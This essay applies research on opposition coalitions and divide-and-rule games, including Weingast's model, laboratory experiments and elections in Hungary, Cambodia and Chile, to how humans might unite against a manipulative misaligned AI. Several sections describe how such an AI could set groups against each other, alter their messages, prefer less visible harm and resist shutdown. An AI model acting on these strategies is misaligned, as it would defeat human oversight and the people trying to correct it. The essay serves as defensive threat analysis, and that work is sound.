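# Lessons from anti-autocrat opposition coalitions for human unity against a manipulative AI

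## What is being compared, and why might the comparison hold?

An electoral authoritarian regime holds multiparty elections but tilts them so that the ruler rarely loses. The ruling party usually dominates the mass media, the courts and the election commission, and opposition parties know that officials may not count their votes fairly. In *The Game of Electoral Fraud and the Ousting of Authoritarian Rule* (2010), Magaloni found that 62% of the world's autocracies were holding multiparty elections by 2000. She notes that some of these elections are mostly for show, while in others the ruler faces real uncertainty. When the outcome is uncertain, it matters a good deal whether the ruler's opponents work together. Often they don't, because they distrust one another. But sometimes they have formed an opposition coalition, an agreement (usually made before an election) to act together against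 the ruler, and some of these coalitions have won, as in Kenya in 2002.

The other side of the comparison is a manipulative AI, meaning a misaligned AI (one pursuing goals its developers and users did not intend) that gains by setting human groups against each other. The groups could be states, companies, political parties or sections of the public. Nobody has identified such a system, so claims about its behaviour can only rest on reasoning about mechanisms. The reasoning here is that if an AI had a position and means similar to the ruler's, the people around it would face similar incentives.

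### Divide and rule as a game

Divide and rule means keeping power by preventing opponents from acting together. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) models how citizens police a ruler as a coordination problem, in which each party's best action depends on what it expects the others to do. The game has a ruler and two groups, A and B. The ruler moves first and may leave both groups alone, rob both, or rob one and share the takings with the other. The groups then choose at the same time whether to challenge him or submit, and a challenge succeeds only if both join.

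The payoffs below come from *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012), which adapted the game for a laboratory experiment. A group that is robbed loses 6 points, of which the ruler gets 3 and the rest are wasted. When he robs only one group, he passes 1 point to the other. A group that challenges him loses 1 point whether or not the challenge works. If the ruler robs nobody, he gets 6 and each group gets 8. Each cell lists the ruler's payoff, then A's, then B's.

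| What the groups do | Ruler robs both | Ruler robs A and pays B |
|---|---|---|
| Both submit | 12, 2, 2 | 8, 2, 9 |
| Only A challenges | 12, 1, 2 | 8, 1, 9 |
| Only B challenges | 12, 2, 1 | 8, 2, 8 |
| Both challenge | 0, 7, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |

Suppose the ruler robs both groups. A group that submits gets 2 whatever the other does. A group that challenges gets 7 if the other joins and 1 if it does not, because a lone challenger loses 1 by challenging and recovers nothing. Joint submission and joint challenge are therefore both stable (game theorists call each an equilibrium), since neither group can do better by changing course alone. Which one occurs depends on what each group expects the other to do. With these numbers, a group does better on average by challenging if it thinks the chance that the other will join is above one in six.

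A has difficulty predicting what B will do because B will act only if B expects A to act, and that depends on what B believes A expects of B. Private resentment is not enough to resolve this, even when both groups feel it and each suspects the other does. Common knowledge would resolve it, meaning that everyone knows a thing, knows that the others know it, and so on. A focal point, which is a date, event or rule that people converge on because each expects the others to, can have a similar effect. The idea comes from Thomas Schelling, and Myerson's *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* ranks it among the most important in social theory. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast 2014) describes a line of research in which law serves as a focal point, with legal institutions announcing one of several equilibria. If A and B both know a public rule that a seizure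 without a court order is the moment to resist, each has grounds to expect the other to act, even though the rule makes neither of them stronger.

Magaloni objects that the citizens in Weingast's game act without institutions. The game has no elections and doesn't explain how a society gets from submission to unity. The objection is fair because an election is a public event with a known date, and the game on its own has no substitute for it.

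A ruler who understands the game will not rob both groups. Rulers in Cason and Mui's experiment learned this quickly. In the first ten rounds, the other two players jointly defeated 69% of attempts to rob both, and after that 95.5% of robberies had a single victim. The right-hand column of the table shows why. If A challenges, B gets 9 by submitting and 7 by joining in. B does better by submitting whatever A does, and A submits too because A can work this out. In a single round between groups that care only about their own payoffs, unity is therefore not stable against a ruler who pays one of them. Talking should not help either, because A would have no reason to believe B's promise of support.

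Repetition can change this. In Weingast's solution, each group defends the other as long as the other has done the same, and stops for good after a betrayal. If B takes the ruler's money, B gains 2 points now (9 instead of 7) and loses 6 in every later round (2 instead of 8), because the ruler then robs both groups and nobody resists. Cason and Mui calculate that the groups can stay united with these payoffs if they value a point in the next round at more than a quarter of a point today. Unity can also survive if B dislikes the ruler's conduct enough to give up a little money to stop it.

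But a ruler can use repetition too, by making B the next victim as a punishment for helping A. The students who played the ruler did this. One set of eight-round games included nine in which only the paid-off player resisted the first robbery and the ruler kept robbing for most of the game. In eight of those nine, he went on to target that player. When the experimenters shuffled the players' labels each round, so that the ruler could not tell who had resisted, joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8% of robberies. Fear of becoming the next target had evidently prevented much joint resistance.

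### Three tests

This game fits almost any adversary that can hurt one group and reward another, so the fit alone proves little. Whether a lesson from opposition coalitions carries over to a manipulative AI depends on three things: whether the AI needs human cooperation, whether people can reliably learn what others will do, and whether they fear each other's victory less than the AI's.

The ruler's zero payoff in the table's bottom row assumes that the groups can take something away from him, which in real regimes is largely the obedience of his own people. Magaloni argues that opposition parties with no military capacity can still force a ruler out, because the threat of massive civil disobedience splits the state apparatus and brings the armed forces over. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could seize power with advanced AI, argues that even dictators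 rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, but that sufficiently advanced AI could replace all of them. An AI that needs people to maintain its data centres, supply its electricity or carry out its plans has the same weakness as the dictator. If robots and other AI systems did those jobs, the AI's payoff would no longer be zero when A and B both challenged it.

The experiment gives direct evidence on whether people can learn what others will do. In some sessions, Cason and Mui let the two groups exchange a single private, nonbinding message before choosing, saying whether they intended to challenge or submit. The figures here leave out the first 20 rounds, when players were still learning. With players regrouped at random every round and no messages, rulers robbed someone 92.5% of the time. Messages alone brought this down to 75.3%. Keeping the same three players together for 50 rounds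 brought it down to 67.4% without messages and 44.3% with them. Repetition of uncertain length, without messages, made no significant difference. Success depended on B's message. When both players announced a challenge, they defeated the ruler in 48% to 70% of cases, depending on the treatment, but when B didn't announce one, they almost never succeeded.

The players were students playing for modest sums, so the percentages may not hold in other settings. Parties and states decide as groups, but this seems unlikely to change the results, because Cason and Mui found the same rates of resistance and of divide-and-conquer in a later experiment where every player was a group. A more serious limit is that the ruler in these sessions could not read or forge the messages. Cason and Mui infer that leaders have an incentive to make their subordinates' communication observable. A manipulative AI might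 run the channel through which A and B talk. If it could alter their messages, A would learn very little from B's announcement, and most of the benefit measured in the laboratory could disappear.

That leaves the groups' fear of each other. In the game A and B have no quarrel, whereas opposition parties usually do, and each may prefer the present ruler to the other party in office. Magaloni represents this with what she calls core voters, who stay loyal to their own party and will not protest against a fraud committed against a different one. Their share grows with polarisation and with ethnic or religious division among the opposition. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, give the same problem a mathematical form. In their model a member gains from a larger coalition only if

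(increase in the chance of winning) × (value of winning) > cost of joining.

The value of winning can be negative for a member that its own side's victory would harm, and better odds will not persuade such a member to join. Two rival states facing a manipulative AI could be in this position if each expected the other to come out of the struggle dominant. But parties that lose to an autocrat often survive to contest the next election, while a misaligned AI that won might leave no next contest for anyone. Groups that believed this would have much stronger reasons to put their rivalry aside than Kenya's parties had, though the AI would gain by keeping each group's attention on the other.

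### The range of capability in which unity matters

If a developer or a single government can switch the AI off, nobody needs a coalition. If the AI needs no humans and can overpower them, it may win however united they are. In Forethought's rough description, such systems would surpass top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence, run in millions of copies, and control robots able to replace soldiers and labourers. The lessons of opposition coalitions bear on the cases in between, where the AI, like the ruler in Weingast's game, can withstand any one group but not most of them together.

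Park and Tegmark's model can be used to sketch the range roughly, although they built it for a different adversary. Two sides fight a series of battles. The human side is split into *m* parts and its opponent into *n* parts, and *s* is the opponent's total strength divided by the humans'. The human side wins each battle with probability 1/(1 + *sm*/*n*). A divided side sends a weaker force into every battle, but it can lose more battles before it loses the war. Park and Tegmark prove that when *s* is large enough, complete unity gives the best chance of winning the war.

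Against a single, undivided opponent (*n* = 1), the formula gives a united human side a 1/(1 + *s*) chance of winning. If the opponent is a fifth as strong as the humans, a united side wins 83% of the time and a side split in two wins 90%, so unity is a slight handicap. The chances are equal when the opponent is half as strong. Against an opponent twice as strong, they are 33% united and 24% split. Against one a hundred times as strong, they are about 1% and 0.5%, so unity still helps, but only by about half a percentage point. No single number captures an AI's strength, and these figures are not forecasts, but they show why we can learn little about very weak or very strong opponents from coalitions that beat autocrats.

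An AI might also leave the range, either by becoming more capable or because people had handed over more of the work it used to depend on them to do. Weingast's route to unity relies on many future rounds in which A and B can reward loyalty and punish betrayal. They cannot count on those rounds if the AI may soon leave the range, and a group that takes the AI's offer today may find no coalition left to join when the AI targets it later.

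### Is the autocrat the AI, or the people using it?

A good objection to this comparison is that a company or faction using AI is a closer counterpart to an autocrat than the AI itself. Forethought considers leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. Park and Tegmark also treat humans as the adversary, describing people and firms invested in replacing human labour who face a movement divided between those AI already harms and those it will harm later. They cite a podcast remark in which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed existing misuse of AI tools over a possible existential crisis, and suggest that such remarks encourage a false choice between present and future harms. The remark fits a divide-and-conquer strategy, but it is weak evidence that anyone was pursuing one.

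If the objection is right, the historical record applies more directly, because the adversary again has human followers who can desert, at least until the faction replaces them with AI systems. The coalition's membership would also change. The company that runs a misaligned AI is a possible ally, perhaps the most valuable one, since it may be able to shut the system down, but if the AI obeys the company, the company is the target. Offers to potential allies would also be more tempting. A faction can promise its supporters a share in its victory, as autocrats do, and some groups will prefer that share to a rival's success. They should be wary of the promise because, as Forethought points out, a leader with enough AI could later replace even his closest allies.

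The two adversaries may be hard to tell apart in practice. An AI in the middle range still depends on people, so from outside it could look like an ordinary faction with very good software, and the faction's own leaders might believe this too. Forethought allows that people might attempt a coup with AI systems that only appear loyal, and hold power for a time before those systems take it for themselves. A coalition would have to oppose such a faction while leaving the faction's members a way to change sides if they discovered that the AI had never been working for them.

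## Does uniting actually defeat autocrats?

Weingast's game explains why a ruler's opponents need each other, but not how often they win once they unite. Political scientists have studied this by comparing elections across countries. In *Liberalizing Electoral Outcomes in Competitive Authoritarian Regimes*, Howard and Roessler (2006) used statistics from many countries and a detailed study of Kenya to examine "liberalizing electoral outcomes", which often bring in a considerably less authoritarian government. They emphasise opposition leaders' choice of whether to form a coalition that can credibly challenge the ruling party or candidate.

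This was good news for oppositions, since party leaders can decide to form a coalition but have little control over the economy or the army. Later studies suggested the result was more conditional. Donno (2013), in *Elections and Democratization in Authoritarian Regimes*, separated competitive authoritarian regimes, where the ruler is relatively weak, from hegemonic ones, where he is much more secure. Using elections from 1990 to 2007, she tested the effects of pressure from opposition coalitions and from foreign governments that made benefits conditional on reform. Pressure made a move to democracy more likely in competitive regimes but not in hegemonic ones. So coalitions seem to work only when the ruler is already vulnerable, much as human unity would matter only against an AI of middling capability.

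Wahman (2012), in *Opposition Coalitions and Democratization by Election*, studied 251 authoritarian elections in 86 countries between 1973 and 2004 and found that coalitions won more often. But he also found evidence that parties are more likely to form a coalition when they have a realistic chance of winning. If so, some of the coalitions' success is due to the circumstances that led parties to form them.

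An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the ruler is weak in 20 elections and strong in 80, and the opposition wins half the elections against weak rulers and a tenth of those against strong ones, whether or not it unites. If coalitions form in ten elections of each kind, they win six of their 20 elections, or 30%. Divided oppositions win 12 of the other 80, or 15%. Coalitions appear to double the chance of victory although they have no effect.

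Wahman also found that the benefit to democracy was short-lived and closely tied to opposition victories. A coalition could help change the government, but there was little sign that a losing coalition made a country more democratic.

### How often coalitions have won

Part of the case for broad coalitions comes from a more recent count by Feldman and McCoy (2024), *Bet on Big-Tent Opposition Electoral Coalitions to Defeat Democratic Backsliding*. Of all 448 elections for a head of state or government between 2013 and mid-2023, they identified 80 in which the opposition faced a leader or party that had already eroded democracy in office. They counted an alliance as a full coalition if it included a significant share of the opposition and was unusual in some way, such as uniting ideologically hostile groups. Oppositions won 50% of the elections in which they formed a full coalition and 23%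 of those in which they formed none. When they formed only a partial coalition, because too few groups joined or several alliances competed, they won 13%.

These are simple percentages from a small number of elections, and they don't control for other differences between the elections. Wahman's objection applies to them, but they are also biased in the opposite direction. Feldman and McCoy found that oppositions formed full coalitions in about a third of the elections where democracy had declined severely, but in only about a tenth of those where the decline was mild. If parties wait to unite until their situation is desperate, coalitions will look less effective than they are.

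The opposition lost every time in the severe cases, whether or not it united. Feldman and McCoy counted a case as severe if the country's score on a liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by at least 0.30. Belarus, Hungary, Tunisia, Turkey and Venezuela met that definition. In the milder cases, broad coalitions won about three times as often as oppositions that formed none. Leaving out the severe cases makes the comparison fairer, but the parties that united may still have had better prospects to begin with.

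My reading would be too generous if it took the 50% as what a coalition can expect.

 A modest benefit, confined to rulers who are already beatable, fits these studies better.

### What happens after a near miss

A coalition that does well and still loses may leave its members worse off than before. Samet calls this outcome a "nearly stunning election" in *When you come at the king*. The scare gives the regime a reason to crack down, and it still has the police, courts and money to do so.

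*A Dangerous Dilemma for Strong Oppositions Under Authoritarianism*, published by CDDRL, a Stanford University research centre, summarises Samet's article, which covers 286 elections between 1990 and 2022 in countries where the same leader or party had ruled for at least ten years. Coalitions ran in 58 of them, and power changed hands in 28. The median vote share was 36% for coalitions and 13% for individual opposition parties. Part of that gap may come from adding the parties' existing votes together, since three parties with 12% each would have 36% between them without attracting any new voters.

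Samet then looked only at the elections that the ruler survived. Moderately strong opposition results were followed by some improvement in democracy, but levels of democracy fell sharply as the opposition's share approached 50%. The damage lasted into at least the medium term and grew over time. Near-losses were somewhat less strongly linked to specific measures of repression and electoral fraud, which CDDRL suggests may be because rulers have other tools, such as keeping the opposition off state media. The opposition's strong result may not have caused the decline, since a ruler who nearly loses may already be in trouble for other reasons and might have cracked down whatever the opposition did.

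Cambodia's opposition was fragmented during the 2000s, partly because the prime minister, Hun Sen, worked to keep it divided. Its strongest party won 22% of the vote in 2008. In 2012 Sam Rainsy and Kem Sokha merged their parties into the Cambodia National Rescue Party. Hun Sen was confident enough to pardon the exiled Rainsy and invite him home for the 2013 election.

The new party won about 45%. The ruling party's share dropped to 48.8%, according to Kyoto Review's *Undermining the Integrity of Elections in Cambodia*. The opposition alleged fraud, refused to take its seats and brought its supporters onto the streets, where the state responded with violence. Hun Sen also made concessions, including a reform of the election commission, and these ended the protests.

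They did not last. By 2015 Hun Sen had withdrawn Rainsy's pardon, and his bodyguards had beaten opposition lawmakers in public. A survey firm hired by his government found that the opposition had become even more popular since 2013, and the 2017 local elections suggested the same. In November 2017 the Supreme Court dissolved the party, and Kem Sokha faced a treason charge. By 2018 the opposition had split again over how to respond, and Hun Sen's allies had no serious opponent that year.

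Hun Sen had tolerated a united opposition because he underestimated it. He learned its strength from the 2013 result and had more than four years to act on that knowledge before the next national election. Samet doesn't conclude that oppositions should avoid coalitions. But a losing opposition seems safest when it does well enough to win concessions without frightening the ruler, and no party can plan for that result.

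### When repression costs the ruler votes

A crackdown can also turn voters against the government. Hern and Jacob's *When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?* covers 105 elections in 63 countries between 1995 and 2024 in which a leader or party sought re-election while eroding democracy. Incumbents lost 22 of the 54 elections in democracies (41%) and 8 of the 51 in autocracies (16%).

Hern and Jacob distinguished repression that any voter can recognise, such as jailing opposition leaders or closing newspapers, from subtler methods, such as packing a court or changing media ownership rules. They compared each country with its own past, averaging repression over the three years before each election. Visible repression was associated with a higher chance that the government lost, mainly in democracies. The association was weaker in autocracies, where voters may recognise the repression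 but be unable to remove the government through a compromised election.

The study does not compare united oppositions with divided ones, so it cannot settle whether uniting helps. It does suggest that Cambodia's opposition had little reason to expect a voter backlash to save it. It also suggests that if people react mainly to harm they can easily recognise, a manipulative AI that understood this would have reason to prefer less obvious harm, the equivalent of packing a court. A coalition against it might then never get the public anger it was counting on.

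### One credible party or a broad front?

In both Hungary and Turkey, a broad opposition front failed and a single party then succeeded. These recent events have led some scholars to question whether breadth was ever the key factor. In *Why Oppositions Lose Together and Win Alone*, Șar and Ayan Musil (2026) reject the view that only a broad pre-election coalition can unseat a dominant party.

Hungary's opposition parties contested the 2022 election as an alliance, United for Hungary, behind one candidate, Péter Márki-Zay, and lost to Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz. In April 2026 Tisza, a newer party led by the former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar, beat Fidesz without a coalition. *Elections in Hungary*, an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW, reported that with 98.9% of votes counted, Tisza had 53% of the vote and 138 of the 199 seats, while Fidesz and its ally had 38% and 55 seats.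 Orbán, who had governed for 16 years, congratulated Magyar.

The electoral system rewards the largest party, which is how 53% of the votes became 69% of the seats. It therefore favours concentrating votes, and Hungarian voters did so. Only one party besides Tisza and Fidesz, the far-right Our Homeland, passed the 5% threshold for entering parliament. Turnout had reached a record 79.5% shortly before the polls closed. OSW infers that Tisza attracted people who had not been voting and people disillusioned with the existing opposition. An alliance of the existing parties would have had more trouble attracting the disillusioned voters.

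In Turkey, two smaller coalitions joined a six-party alliance in 2023 to support Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu for president against Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and lost. The following year, the Republican People's Party (CHP) ran alone and won the local elections. That win is weaker evidence than Hungary's because Erdoğan's own office was not at stake. Șar and Ayan Musil leave open whether the CHP can win nationally as repression increases. If it can't, its success in 2024 may prove more like Cambodia in 2013 than Hungary in 2026.

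The claim that only broad coalitions can win was already too strong, since oppositions without one won 23% of the elections in Feldman and McCoy's count. But evidence from two countries can't easily overturn the claim that coalitions improve the odds, especially when those countries stand out because their results were surprising. Much else had also changed between the elections. Șar and Ayan Musil also point out that EU membership obliged Orbán to keep up legal appearances, while Turkey's strategic importance left Erdoğan freer to use open repression. A party that succeeds against a ruler like Orbán might not survive under one like Erdoğan.

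The old and new studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Howard and Roessler valued coalitions as a way to mount a credible challenge, and Șar and Ayan Musil describe another way to mount one. In Weingast's terms, voters who want change need to know whom other voters will back. A coalition can show them, if they believe it will hold together, and so can a single party with a clear lead. A half-formed alliance does this badly, which may be why partial coalitions had the worst record, though there are too few cases to be sure.

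This would be hard to turn into a plan, however, because consolidation came about more through contingency than design, according to Șar and Ayan Musil. Similarly, in Guatemala in 2023, the authorities disqualified four reformist candidates, and Bernardo Arévalo, who had been polling below 5%, unexpectedly reached the runoff and won. Poland's opposition won the same year with a formal pact for the senate election and, in the lower house, a coalition that formed only after the vote. Poland had already crossed Feldman and McCoy's threshold for severe decline, so an opposition can still win after that point.

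### How many blocs should fight?

Park and Tegmark's battle model gives us a way to think about concentration without relying on elections. It describes a movement against AI replacing human work, so it is useful here mainly for showing what the advantage of unity depends on.

The conflict moves along a line of positions numbered from 0 to *m* + *n*, where *m* is the number of human blocs and *n* the number of parts on the opposing side. It starts at position *n*. Each battle the human side wins moves it one step towards 0, where the humans win the conflict, and each battle they lose moves it one step towards *m* + *n*, where they lose. The humans therefore need to get *n* wins ahead before their opponents get *m* wins ahead. Their overall chance of success is

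q = (1 − (sm/n)^m) / (1 − (sm/n)^(m+n)).

As before, *s* is the opponents' total strength divided by the humans', so *sm*/*n* is the strength of one part of the opposing side divided by that of one human bloc. If it equals 1, every battle is even and *q* is *m*/(*m* + *n*).

The table gives results for an opponent in ten parts (*n* = 10).

| Human blocs (*m*) | Wins a battle, *s* = 2 | Wins the conflict, *s* = 2 | Wins a battle, *s* = 4 | Wins the conflict, *s* = 4 |
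|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 80% | 71% | 60% |
| 2 | 71% | 84% | 56% | 39% |
| 3 | 63% | 79% | 45% | 8% |
| 5 | 50% | 33% | 33% | 0.1% |

Against an opponent four times as strong, one bloc does far better than two, and five have almost no chance. Against an opponent twice as strong, two blocs do slightly better than one, because a single bloc has no reserve and loses the conflict if it loses the first battle. At *s* = 4, a single bloc loses the first battle 29% of the time, which accounts for most of its 40% chance of failure. The result closely resembles Samet's warning about near misses, since putting everything into one attempt can be the best strategy available and still leave nothing to fall back on.

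The results depend on the assumption, which Park and Tegmark chose for simplicity, that each side's chance of winning a battle is proportional to the strength it sends. They also give a more general version in which luck can matter more or less. If their randomness parameter is 2 instead of 1, the chances at *s* = 4 become 37% for one bloc, 27% for two and 2.6% for five, so unity is still best, but by a smaller margin.

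Two other assumptions matter more for the comparison with real coalitions. The first is that blocs lose no strength when they merge. Real coalitions can lose supporters who dislike one of the members, as may have happened with Hungary's old opposition parties. At *s* = 4, merging two blocs stops being worthwhile if it drives away more than about 35% of their combined strength. The second assumption concerns how divided the opponent is. The united side wins 60% of the time against ten separate parts, but only 20% against a single opponent with the same total strength. An AI might run as thousands of copies, but the 20% figure would apply if the copies shared the same aims and coordinated well.

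### What kind of unity, and at what risk?

Overall, the evidence favours concentrating effort behind one credible challenger over building the largest possible coalition. A broad coalition helps when it makes the challenge credible, but it can hurt when its members cannot agree or put off each other's supporters. For people facing a manipulative AI, this would mean having a common plan that enough of them expect the others to carry out, without needing a shared ideology or a single organisation.

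But Hungary's route may be less available to people uniting against an AI. Tisza could bypass the leaders of the older parties because voters were free to move to it one by one, and it needed only enough votes to win. Nobody can bypass a government that controls data centres on its own territory. If an AI could run from any one of ten countries, closing it down in nine might not be enough, and the tenth would have to join even if the others distrusted it. Breadth could then matter more against an AI than it did against Orbán, but it would depend on how many groups held something the AI could survive on rather than how many opposed it.

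A near miss would probably be dangerous against an AI too. A failed attempt to shut down or confine it could leave it with computers, money and human helpers that the coalition had not reached. The AI would also have learned which groups took part and what they could do. Hun Sen took more than four years after the close 2013 election to ban the opposition party, but a capable AI might not need as long.

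Hun Sen became more repressive when he discovered that he could lose. A failed attempt to stop a manipulative AI might change its motives less. If the AI already expected people to try to stop it, it would have been preparing anyway, and the attempt would give it information but no new motive. The risk of provoking it would be highest if it had been tolerating regulators and rival groups because it thought them harmless.

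Even if a coalition failed to shut an AI down completely, closing most of its data centres would weaken it, as long as the AI could not quickly replace them. A lost election does not weaken an autocrat in this way. Cambodia's opposition won 45% of the vote, but the ruler lost none of his control over the police or courts. It is therefore safer to begin with measures that permanently reduce what the AI can do than with measures that only reveal who its opponents are.

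Whether to make the attempt depends on what would happen otherwise. An opposition that waits may have a better chance against an autocrat at the next election, so it can lose a lot by trying now and narrowly failing. If people wait while an AI becomes more capable, their chances may only get worse. If so, they would lose less by narrowly failing than Cambodia's opposition did. They would still need to be careful about accepting concessions after a partial success. An AI might agree to monitoring, for example, much as Hun Sen agreed to reform the election commission, and then stop cooperating once the coalition had dispersed.

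## What event could make everyone act at once, as an election does?

Even a plan that everyone supports can fail if each group waits for another to start. An election removes this problem because its date is public, every voter answers the same question, and everyone knows beforehand what share of the vote wins. Electoral law settles all of this, so groups that distrust one another don't have to negotiate it. People facing a manipulative AI have nothing comparable, so they would need an event with a similar effect or an arrangement made in advance.

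### Chile's plebiscite

General Augusto Pinochet ruled Chile after the 1973 coup. His regime's 1980 constitution gave him eight years as president, followed by a plebiscite in which voters would say yes or no to a single candidate chosen by the military junta. The junta chose Pinochet. The opposition was slow to accept this contest, according to Merloe's *Standing with Democracy over Military Dictatorship*. In 1985, 11 parties signed an accord demanding direct presidential elections instead, but the junta did not recognise it. By early 1988, 16 parties had decided to contest the plebiscite despite its unfair terms, and they formed a joint campaign for a No vote.

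A yes-or-no question suited parties that agreed on little except removing Pinochet. They could wait to choose his successor until the general election that would follow a year later.

But a date and a question were not enough to defeat the regime, which had won the 1980 referendum on the constitution. The Swiss broadcaster Swissinfo points out that in 1988 Chile had a voter register, and the opposition had a public platform and could organise a parallel count. None of these existed in 1980, when the regime could announce almost any result it liked.

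On 5 October 1988, more than 97% of registered voters turned out, and nearly 56% of the valid votes were for No. At about 10 p.m. the official count stalled with Yes ahead, although the independent counts showed No ahead. According to declassified US documents published by the National Security Archive (2018), a research organisation in Washington, Pinochet had planned to provoke violence in the streets and use it as an excuse to annul the vote, but the police refused an order to lift their cordon against demonstrations. At 1 a.m. he asked the rest of the junta for emergency powers. The air force commander, Fernando Matthei, replied that Pinochet had had his chance as the official candidate and lost. The others refused too. An hour later, Merloe writes, officials announced that No was ahead.

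Merloe works for the National Democratic Institute, an American organisation that advised the No campaign and sent observers, so he may give outside helpers more credit than a neutral historian would. American officials had also warned the regime not to cancel the vote, and the result alone might not have been enough. Still, it let Matthei appeal to a rule in Pinochet's own constitution.

### Why stolen elections start revolts

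Chile's junta gave way without crowds having to force it. In Serbia in 2000, Georgia in 2003, Ukraine in 2004 and Kyrgyzstan in 2005, governments tried to keep power through fraudulent elections, and mass protests brought them down. The political scientist Joshua Tucker argued in 2007 that the fraud had given people with similar grievances a focal point. *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power* (Little, Tucker and LaGatta, 2013) presents a formal model of protest after elections.

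In ordinary times, a driver who refuses to bribe a policeman takes a risk alone and changes nothing. A stolen national election wrongs millions of people at once, so each of them has reason to expect that others will protest too, and a large crowd is safer than a small one. They also have more to gain than the driver, since reversing the fraud would change the government, and they need to act before the false winner takes office. This works only if people are confident that fraud decided the result. The argument also doesn't explain why one more person should join a crowd of 100,000 rather than stay home.

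Rulers can learn from such revolts. Tucker (2009), in *Electoral Fraud*, suggested that some post-communist governments had come to see last-minute manipulation as unreliable and had begun falsifying elections before polling day. A manipulative AI that learned the same lesson would try to influence how an incident is defined, or who measures it, well before one happened.

### When a threshold can bind a ruler

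In Little, Tucker and LaGatta's model, an election is only a public signal of how popular the ruler is:

e = ω + x + ν.

Here *e* is the announced result, *ω* is the ruler's average popularity among people who might protest, *x* is fraud and *ν* is random error. The ruler sees the result and either leaves or stays. If he stays, each citizen decides whether to protest, knowing their own opinion of him but not other people's. For a citizen with opinion *θ*, which is negative if they dislike the ruler, the gain from protesting is

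−bθ − c − k(1 − ρ).

The first term is the satisfaction of opposing a ruler one dislikes, and *c* is a fixed cost such as lost wages. The last term is the danger, which shrinks as *ρ*, the share of citizens protesting, approaches 1. Little and colleagues treat *b* as a measure of polarisation. When *b* is high, people act more on their own feelings and less on what they expect others to do.

As an invented example, let *k* = 1, *c* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3, and suppose a perfectly accurate election shows that the ruler's popularity averages −2, with a standard deviation of 1. About 98% of citizens then dislike the ruler. Yet the model has two stable outcomes, one in which 92% of citizens protest and one in which only 8% do. Both are self-fulfilling, like joint challenge and joint submission in Weingast's game.

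A legal threshold can determine whether citizens protest together. If they expect a mass protest whenever a ruler with less than half the vote refuses to leave, a losing ruler expects it too. He then usually leaves before anyone has to march, even if he doesn't respect the law.

If only one level of protest is possible after each result, however, a rule can't change how many people protest. The ruler may still fall after a bad enough result, but the vote share at which he falls depends on how difficult or risky it is to protest, among other things, and could be far from 50%. He also has reason to stay in office until he sees how many people protest, as Slobodan Milošević did in Serbia.

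Little and colleagues find that two outcomes tend to be possible when the election result is informative and citizens are not too polarised. The table applies their equation to the same invented society, assuming that people could estimate the ruler's popularity beforehand with a standard deviation of 1.

| Typical error in the result (standard deviation) | Highest polarisation (*b*) at which a threshold can work |
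|---|---|
| No result at all | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 |
| No error | 0.40 |

The top row is consistent with a caveat in the paper's appendix, that a threshold can sometimes work even when the result is uninformative. The paper's main proposition implies that a precise enough result is always sufficient, but the bottom row shows that, by the paper's own equation, even a perfect result is not sufficient once polarisation passes about 0.40.

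An adversary could exploit this without shifting the result in its own favour. If polarisation is 0.25, doubling the typical error from 0.5 to 1 stops the threshold from working. The damage comes from uncertainty about the amount of fraud, because citizens could subtract a known amount.

Adding polarisation is riskier for the adversary. If *b* rises from 0.3 to 0.5 in the invented society, the threshold stops working, but 96% of citizens protest anyway, because nearly all of them dislike the ruler and now feel it more strongly. An AI that stirred up feelings about itself could also provoke more protest. It would do better to turn its opponents against each other, but this model doesn't include conflict between citizens.

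Raising *c*, the cost of action, could be simpler still. With *b* back at 0.3, increasing *c* from 0.10 to 0.15 removes the high-protest outcome, and only about 5% of citizens protest. If firms and governments came to rely on an AI every day, the cost of acting against it would rise even if the AI made no threats.

### Could an AI incident do the same?

In a later draft, Little and colleagues point out that people with full information about one another could treat even a random number as an election result, if everyone expected everyone else to obey it. When people are unsure how others feel, a random number no longer helps, because they need a signal of how many others dislike the ruler.

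An election can make everyone act at once because it counts how many people oppose the autocrat. An AI incident provides evidence about the AI, so a government that reads about it may become more worried but still not know whether a rival government is worried too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote in 2017 that there would be no fire alarm for human-level AI. People in a room filling with smoke often sit still because nobody else is moving. An alarm may tell them little new about the fire, but it makes leaving acceptable because everyone knows that the others have heard it too. Katja Grace, of the research project AI Impacts, replied that a group can start to act without an alarm, as evidence builds up and a few people make it easier for others to speak. Her reply is persuasive about public opinion, which often shifts gradually. It is less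 helpful when several groups must act in the same week, because gradually rising concern gives them no reason to pick that week.

A warning shot is an AI incident, short of catastrophe, that might persuade people to act. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives reasons not to count on one. It argues that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. It adds that a system that makes clumsy mistakes is probably much weaker than the most dangerous kind, so its developers could blame a disaster on its stupidity and propose a smarter model as the fix. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a minor disaster might lead to a ban on superintelligence research if officials already wanted one. They compare this to the American overthrow of Iraq's government, which some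 officials had wanted before the September 11 attacks.

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues that people have to infer that an event was a warning shot. By definition nothing terrible happened, so one person sees a narrow escape where another sees a bug that the developer has since fixed. He was responding to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose threats to users in 2023 struck many people as funny. Election results also need interpreting. A rule determines whether 48% of the vote is a defeat, and it works because it exists before anyone knows whom it will hurt.

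Other disasters suggest that preparation can matter more than the size of the shock. Within five months of the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments had adopted two binding conventions, one on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping each other afterwards. Fallout had crossed borders, and its source was clear. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had experts who could draft a treaty, and members on both sides of the Cold War. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan.

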